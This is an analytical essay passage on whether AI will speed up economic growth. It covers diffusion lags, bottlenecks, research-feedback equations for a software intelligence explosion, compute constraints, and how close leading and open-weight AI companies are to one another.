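The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, individuals choosing to use those products, and that use spreading through society. Laboratories can invent methods faster, but the other steps depend on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, especially where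 mistakes are dangerous.

One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Hospitals that had learned to distrust such tools would be right to adopt the next one slowly, even if it was much better.

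Jones, in an essay also published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), borrows the phrase "normal technology" for the slower of two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years. He expects the outcome to fall somewhere between that and a great acceleration. (Jones took a paid position at the AI company Anthropic in June, after finishing the essay.) In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but expect this to affect growth only with "long and variable lags".

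AI has some advantages over the electric motor. It runs on computers and phones that people already own, and it can help write the software and instructions that a reorganised office needs. But a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is likely to gain little, like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts.

Slow diffusion is also a weaker argument against a local takeoff than against fast growth in general. An AI laboratory can use its newest system the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulators or for customers to redesign their offices. If everyone else takes ten years to use the same system well, the gap between the laboratory and the rest of the economy widens.

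### Ways around a bottleneck

People can aim research at bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks. The weak-link formula implies this incentive, because spending shifts towards the tasks that stay scarce. If AI designs thousands of promising drugs a year, anyone who finds a way to halve the length of trials can charge a lot for it.

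But builders, nurseries and care homes have long had this incentive to get more done with fewer people, and they have made slow progress. The historical estimates of automation already reflect whatever effort people put into these bottlenecks. Coey's point would change the forecast much only if AI makes that effort more productive than it used to be. That is possible, but we can't infer it from the incentive alone.

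Substitution also gets easier with time. If a restaurant loses its cook tonight, more waiters won't help. Over ten years, the owner can buy ready-made dishes, install automatic ovens or open a different kind of restaurant. Jones and Tonetti account for part of this. In their model, machines replace labour more easily once firms can automate new tasks, and people can find new procedures for old tasks. But the list of tasks is fixed, and *σ* stays at 0.3 throughout the simulation. If customers and firms can also learn to do without some tasks altogether, the right *σ* for a forecast of several decades may be well above the one that fits a few years. Raising *σ* from 0.3 to 0.8 turns a 19% gain from free cognitive work into a fivefold one, so this uncertainty is a serious weakness in any long-range forecast of small effects.

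Perhaps the most important disagreement is whether the past is a guide to automation by a general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. It also argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. The post predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, *σ* hardly matters, because there will soon be few important tasks that only people can do.

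The disagreement is large. ChatGPT estimated that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, it would take more than 170 years for that share to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 70 years. Getting there in fourteen years would require a rate of about 21%, five times the computer industry's.

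The model allows such a speed, and Coey is right that nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", copies of an AI that a company can buy as it now buys machines, so that labour would no longer be the slow-growing input. The existing model can already represent them as machines that suddenly become good at a great many tasks, but we can't learn from an economic model fitted to the past whether AI will do that.

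AI has taken over much of software engineering in a few years, which gives the critics some support. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades are mostly jobs done in person, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor thinks the rapid progress on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering. That may turn out to be true, but success at programming is only indirect evidence for it.

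Finally, a growing AI sector might not need the tasks that hold back everyone else. Bayesian Investor says some work may resist automation, but not the work needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". Dementia care is a weak link in a country's well-being and a slow-growing part of its output, but nobody needs it to build a chip factory. If machines could do everything required to make more machines, including mining, construction and power generation, they could multiply without waiting for dementia care to become more productive. If a sector started with 1% of the world's machines and doubled its stock every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would have more than everyone else combined in seven years.

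The objection that a sector could grow quickly by supplying its own inputs bears most directly on a single project, but it is also the least developed. Such a sector would still need land, ore, energy and permission to build, and for now AI companies depend on outside suppliers for nearly all their equipment. Even one input that only outsiders could make could limit the sector's growth. But the bottleneck argument is mainly about total output, most of which consists of goods and services that people want for themselves. It is a weaker argument against one well-supplied project growing very fast while everyone else's income rises by 2% a year.

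Bottlenecks also don't protect an economy from harm. When an economy depends on every link, breaking one can do great damage. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker would need only one such skill, while faster growth requires machines to become good at nearly everything.

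## When automated research makes growth explode

Bottlenecks limit how much a better AI can add to output, but they don't determine how quickly AI itself can improve once it does the research. In economists' standard equation for research, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If AI replaces human researchers, the same equation allows growth to explode.

### The equation for new ideas

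Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses,

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.5, they make only 41% more. The exponent *β* shows how quickly ideas get harder to find.

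Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth as technology improves. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 1.6, the number of researchers has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%.

Now suppose AI can do research as well as people, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing provides. With an amount of computing *C*, the supply of researchers is *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this in place of *L* gives

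d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Even if nobody adds a single chip, growth is hyperbolic when *λ* is larger than *β*. Here is one case on each side of the line, both starting with efficiency that doubles in six months:

| | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.6 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 2.9 years | 10 years |
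| Time to improve about a millionfold | 3.6 years | 50 years |
| Infinite efficiency | After 3.9 years | Never |

Small differences in the exponents separate these two futures, but even research that fails the test could have large effects. If automation suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by ten in the right-hand case, progress would speed up about fourfold, and software would improve a thousandfold before the pace fell back to its original level.

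The equation includes the number of AI researchers but not how clever they are. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably matter little. Ord considers the equation something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Measuring the returns to research

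Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, *λ* ÷ *β*, called the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency, the returns are 1. If the returns are above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns by comparing improvements in AI software with growth in the number of published papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results beside other estimates:

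| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

These results look fairly favourable to an explosion, but paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision, and a count of papers about language misses that work.

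Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure, using OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly 3-fold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, the returns come to about 0.96. This measure leaves out academics whose ideas OpenAI used. Their resources probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

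A larger problem is that laboratories in the past added both people and computing, while a software-only explosion would add AI researchers but keep computing fixed. If labour accounts for only a third of the effective research input, the relevant returns are a third as large. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates also fall below 1. Whether this correction is right depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

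### Compute as a bottleneck

Chips run AI researchers, but they also run the experiments that show whether a new idea works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added these experiments to Jones's equation. The condition for an explosion now depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between research labour and computing used for research:

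| *σ* | What an explosion at fixed compute requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* greater than *β* |
| Exactly 1 | *λ* × labour's weight in research greater than *β* |
| Below 1 | *β* below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very unlikely. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu studied four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing and employees are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

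But useful experiments may need to grow along with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated *σ* using the number of experiments of nearly the largest size that a laboratory can afford. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. That is effectively zero, which would mean that extra thinking cannot make up for missing experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that figure would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the ratio changed over time, the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, because by another estimate about 90% of OpenAI's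 research computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already answered an earlier version of the objection from Epoch AI. Epoch used a *σ* of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. Under the weak-link formula, if labour and computing start with equal weight, research can then reach at most about six times its present speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. The limit is two times if *σ* is 0.5, about 30 times if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 times if it is 0.91.

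Forethought considers a limit below ten implausible. A huge number of excellent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has fewer such opportunities. The manufacturing estimates also come from modest changes in the number of workers, and don't measure the effect of workers getting much smarter. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.7, though Forethought's own range rests mainly on judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

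Forethought also observes that training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing for a decade, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments by the end of it. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is fairly strong evidence against a *σ* of zero, at which extra staff could not have made up for the missing experiments, but much weaker evidence against 0.7. Forethought put the chance of a software explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%. It defined an explosion as a gain within a year, without new hardware, equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute.

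Training may cause a separate bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mostly at large scale. In an extreme version of the paper's example, a model trained with 10 units of computing can't benefit from algorithms better than level 10, so an AI that discovers level-1,000 algorithms would need more chips to benefit fully from them. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If computing were fixed, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

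Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. That would address the question much more directly than company payrolls do, although testing ideas at the largest scale would require a laboratory to give up a lot of computing.

### How strong the loop is in late 2026

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research today to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the returns to research are 1, a gain of that size must roughly double research effort to keep up the pace, or about 15% per point.

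Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point has so far raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the benefit of each extra point is rising.

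The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the listed estimates go as high as tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls below 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Both percentages are too uncertain for us to infer much from comparing them.

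Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If AI makes half the work of training a model almost effortless, the other half limits how fast research can go. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, but not much at jobs where success is hard to judge. Software research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

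Tadepalli's October paper separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. The simple equation implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field, which is hard to believe. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires progress in both, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't, and without efficiency gains the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

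| | Returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both must exceed 1, which happened in 49% of cases when Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it partly reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of cases. Better data on efficiency would remove about 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined.

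The capability figure relies on Tadepalli's strong assumption that a task is automated once AI models can complete tasks of that length half the time. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures this length and finds that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling removes 60% of the work that still needs people, so three doublings, or about 13 months, would leave only around 6% of it. Real research projects probably contain more long and poorly defined tasks than METR's tests do. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental and training compute, so it doesn't address the bottleneck objection.

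### Why the loop's duration matters

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose each generation adds the square of the current capability. If capability starts at 10, the next three generations reach 110, 12,210 and about 149 million. Growth is much faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability reaches infinity a tenth of the way through the first generation, before any new system exists.

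Ord proves that an infinite result by a finite date requires infinitely many generations before that date. Their durations must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. If the first takes two years and each one after that takes half as long as the last, they all fit into four years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, so the result is not infinite at any date. When infinitely many generations do fit into a finite time, even a fixed gain from each one is enough to make the result infinite, so the rate at which generations get shorter matters most.

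Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, but without a better model it will probably run out of useful changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. Ord therefore expects generation times to reach a minimum. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off as the technology approached its limits.

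This rules out a literal infinity, which hardly anyone expected, but it is much less reassuring about speed. If capability doubled with each generation and no generation could take less than a month, a year of progress could still multiply capability about 4,000 times. However, the ratio between a leader's capability and that of a follower a fixed number of months behind would eventually stop growing. A rising growth rate also does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Capability could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continue in that pattern without ever becoming infinite.

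### When several weak loops combine

Software research could contribute to explosive growth even if it could not cause it alone. In their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another. For instance, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more automated software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind.

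Suppose an economy has only two technologies, software and chips. Making software 1% better raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.5%. Making chips 1% better raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.4% and in chips by 0.6%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because making it 1% better raises its own yearly improvement by less than 1%. But when both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. If each technology's effect on the other were only 0.2%, the totals would be 0.9% for software and 0.8% for chips, and growth would slow down.

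For growth to explode, the technological and economic loops must together be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of research elsewhere, and growth reaches infinity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The same assumption separates Jones and Tonetti's slow futures from their explosive ones. Although 5% is a small share, theimulation starts by assuming that software research is completely automated, which is the hardest step.

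### The case for an economy-wide explosion

Growth could accelerate greatly even without a self-sustaining loop in research. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which machines can do essentially all work. They found that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, but automating research alone might not.

Automation could make growth explode because the workforce is now hard to expand. If capital earns a third of income, doubling all machines and buildings while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 26%. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines and buildings doubles output. The extra output could then pay for more researchers, restoring the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke.

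Automation makes growth explode only if AI workers are cheap. Suppose one costs $100,000, including its chips, its robot body and its share of a power station, and produces $50,000 a year after upkeep. If its owners reinvest half of that, the number of AI workers grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years. If each worker costs $1 million instead, the number grows by only 2.5% a year, which is an ordinary growth rate.

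One objection is that some inputs, such as land, can't be multiplied. If land accounts for 10% of income and keeps that share, doubling everything else raises output about 1.87-fold. Productivity would have to rise by 7% with each doubling to make up the difference, which is quite possible if AI is also doing research. The problem is more serious if land's share keeps rising because nothing can replace it. Physical limits must eventually stop growth, but they may be a long way off. The economy would take about 230 years to grow a thousandfold at 3% a year and 26 years at 30%.

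Regulation could be a bigger obstacle. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. That is small compared with what the largest technology companies plan to spend. A country that allowed rapid automation might also grow so much faster than its neighbours that they felt pressure to follow. That pressure would weaken if the major powers agreed on limits, or if a serious accident made voters everywhere less willing to accept the risk.

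People might also keep paying for teachers, carers or performers because they are human, and those jobs would then keep limiting growth. Firms may also delay using AIs they can't trust with important work. Neither objection rules out explosive growth, but both could delay it beyond the point when AI becomes technically able to do every job.

An economy-wide explosion therefore seems plausible if AI can cheaply replace nearly all human labour. To be highly confident of one, we would need to know how soon that will happen, how governments will respond and which physical inputs will run short, all of which the models have to assume.

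### One company or many

A software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already has. Growth that depends on more or better chips involves chip designers, toolmakers, mines and power stations, most of which belong to other people. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers whether each kind of loop would be enough to keep progress accelerating by itself:

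| Loop | Chance that it is enough | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 50% | Existing chips and AI researchers |
| Better chips | About 65% | New designs and ways to manufacture them |
| More chips | About 80% | New factories, materials and energy |

By these rough judgements, the loop that one company could most easily keep to itself is also the least likely to sustain an acceleration. The loops more likely to sustain one take longer, because people or robots have to build things, and they involve many more firms.

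A company's share of computing also affects its chances. In the equation, the exponents determine whether growth explodes, and the amount of computing sets its starting speed. Suppose the explosive case from earlier, in which efficiency doubles in six months, describes a field of ten equal companies that share their discoveries. With *λ* at 0.8, one of them working in isolation would start at about 16% of the field's speed. Its first doubling would take just over three years, and it would need about 24 years to reach the infinity that the field reached in four. An isolated company with half the field's computing would start at 57% of the field's speed. In both cases, the company would do better if it read the others' work.

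A single company can also use the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and that this can happen without noticeably changing world output. But the company shares its chip suppliers with its rivals unless it can pay enough to reserve the chips or learns to make its own.

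## Whether frontier AI is being built by many players or few

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, come from a small number of companies. A company that hoped to break away would have to stay ahead of the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model has led for much more than three months.

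### How close the leading companies are

A company can stay ahead even if each of its models leads only briefly, because the model that overtakes the leader may be its own. On Epoch's scores, an OpenAI model ranked first for most of the time between August 2025 and June 2026, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks. But OpenAI's margins were small, and its rivals reached each level fairly soon. The table uses the same scores to compare some 2026 models with the first rival model to come within a point of each.

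| Company and model | Released | Earlier rival at about that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 17 weeks |
| Z.ai (China), GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 30 weeks |

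These delays are rough estimates, because each score could be wrong by several points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an error of one point changes a delay by nearly four weeks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on its own index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six companies had a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. More companies will pass a fixed threshold as everyone improves, even if none of them gets closer to the leader, so the gap at the top is more informative. Anthropic's lead shrank from four points to one over the same weeks, and the top three models came from three different companies. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on a revised version of the index.

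The leading companies are probably a few months apart at most, at least in what they have released. That gap is much smaller than UberTool would need, but there are also far fewer leading companies than the thousands of firms in the economist's picture. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two companies at a time have been at the front of the Artificial Analysis index.

### China and downloadable models

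Most leading American companies sell access to their models but don't publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models so that anyone can download and run them. Comparing Chinese with American models is therefore a good deal like comparing open with closed ones.

Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of simulated versions of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points,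 or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Others have used different tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, converted Artificial Analysis scores into months of lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skill, as did Epoch AI in a result listed in its *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also averaged the gap between countries since 2023.

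| What lags | Measured by | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Open models, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| Open models, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Open models, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |
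| Open models at hacking, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 |
| Open models at hacking, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. A single release can also change the answer. yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024, whereas *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025. Both could be right, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, which may have narrowed the gap.

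The measured gap between the top model and the best open one seems to depend more on the kind of test than on the month. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. The gap went from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, as open before its weights were out. The best model that people could download at the time was 26 points behind. Moonshot later published the weights, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the wider gap is not purely a sign that open models had trained for the public tests, but it is a good reason to distrust the smallest estimates.

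The same problem affects claims about China. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key general tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

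In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle rather than a steady trend. A leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did. They find that open models take about half as long to catch up with each new approach as with the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of reliable AI agents.

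The leading companies also sped up between those two periods, from one release every 120 days to one every 51 days. Measured in releases, the delay therefore grew from about two to nearly three. Each release may now be a smaller step, but the shorter delay doesn't mean that open models are twice as close to the front, because a follower can catch up faster without getting any closer if the leader speeds up too.

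### How knowledge moves between companies

AI developers learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) examines how knowledge spreads in these ways. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

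Much of this knowledge moves in both directions. Leading companies read DeepSeek's papers and can study any open model. They can also outbid smaller rivals for researchers. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Ho therefore doubts that papers and staff moves do much to help companies with less computing power catch up.

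Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, mostly helps whoever is behind. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It takes only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to pass on a good deal of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

A distilled model is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. On one set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same active size scored 62.1%, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8%. Distillation also can't easily replace the long trial-and-error training that teaches a model to act on its own. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the computing a company needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

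A rough calculation supports this. Each year, OpenAI's computing grows about 3.7-fold and its software efficiency threefold, for a combined gain of about 11-fold. If capability depends on the product of the two, a company with a tenth of the computing and equally good software should be nearly a year behind. A seven-month gap corresponds to only a fourfold shortage of computing. Copying and more careful use of chips might account for the difference.

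Fast copying also limits the lead of a secretive company that reads everyone else's work. If the company makes 30% of the field's discoveries and keeps each one secret for six months, it can be at most about eight weeks ahead. To get a year ahead with the same share of discoveries, it would have to keep each one secret for more than three years.

### Two companies and the same kind of discovery

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers.

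This looks like a modern version of Bell and Gray, and it fits Merton's explanation of why such coincidences happen. The two companies had similar tools, were looking at the same problem, and knew it was worth looking. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The companies say that the December weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so OpenAI was probably not just extending a published method. But anyone who read about the July attacks would have learned that an AI could do original work of this kind.

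It is less clear that the two made the same discovery. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are keeping their methods and exact dates secret. If one was several months ahead of the other, the case is better evidence of short leads than of simultaneous invention. The case also has a selection problem, as Ogburn and Thomas's list does, because a company that was alone in finding such a weakness might have told only the government, and nobody else would have heard of it.

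The case also suggests that the leading group is small. Only two companies have announced such a result, although they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both to suspend their work on cryptography. A government would have little hope of making that request of two hundred companies.

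### Concentrated computing and unreleased models

Unequal access to computing power is the strongest reason to expect the leading group to stay small. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Ho, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. A company with few chips has to train smaller systems and run fewer experiments. The modern language model and the reasoning model both came from companies with plenty of computing power, Google and OpenAI. Ho expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, because American export controls limit the chips that China can buy and Chinese factories can't yet replace them.

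Public scores also leave out models that a company has not yet released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. If a Chinese rival released its models as soon as they were ready, a gap of seven months between public models would mean a real gap of almost eleven. If the rival also waited four months, the real gap would be about seven.

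Companies may hold back particular abilities as well as whole models. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Withholding a model prevents distillation, since nobody can train on answers they never see. Safety precautions could therefore make leads last longer even if no company wants that.

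The leading companies also use their own models to do a growing share of their research, which is the practice in the industry that most resembles UberTool. If a company seven weeks ahead of its rival then did research twice as fast for six months, it would gain another six months of ordinary progress.

Companies' published figures don't show whether anything like this is happening. The fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic is the engineers' own estimate. OpenAI's share of research computing that runs coding models grew 100-fold, but that measures how much the company uses the models, not how much sooner its next model arrives. A better measure would compare how long similar research projects take with and without a company's newest model, using the same staff and computing.

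In April, Ho described the advantage from in-house AI as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected this to change within a few years. He added that the advantage could widen the gap between companies with many chips and companies with few, even if their shares of the world's chips stayed the same. This would not necessarily produce a single winner. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got the same boost, they would stay about the same number of months apart while everyone else fell behind. One of them would break away only if its AI helped it much more than the others' AIs helped them.

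### What even the leader has to buy

No AI company makes everything it needs. Most use chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures on ASML's machines. Google designs its own chips but still depends on TSMC to make them. All of them need buildings, memory chips and a lot of electricity. The leader's competitors can usually buy any improvement that Nvidia or ASML makes, as in Hanson's account of shared suppliers.

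The same dependence can protect a leader. When a few firms supply everyone, whoever pays the most or has the right government's support can get chips first. Export controls work against Chinese companies because those companies can't easily buy advanced chips elsewhere. Restricting access this way would be much harder if the suppliers had many small competitors.

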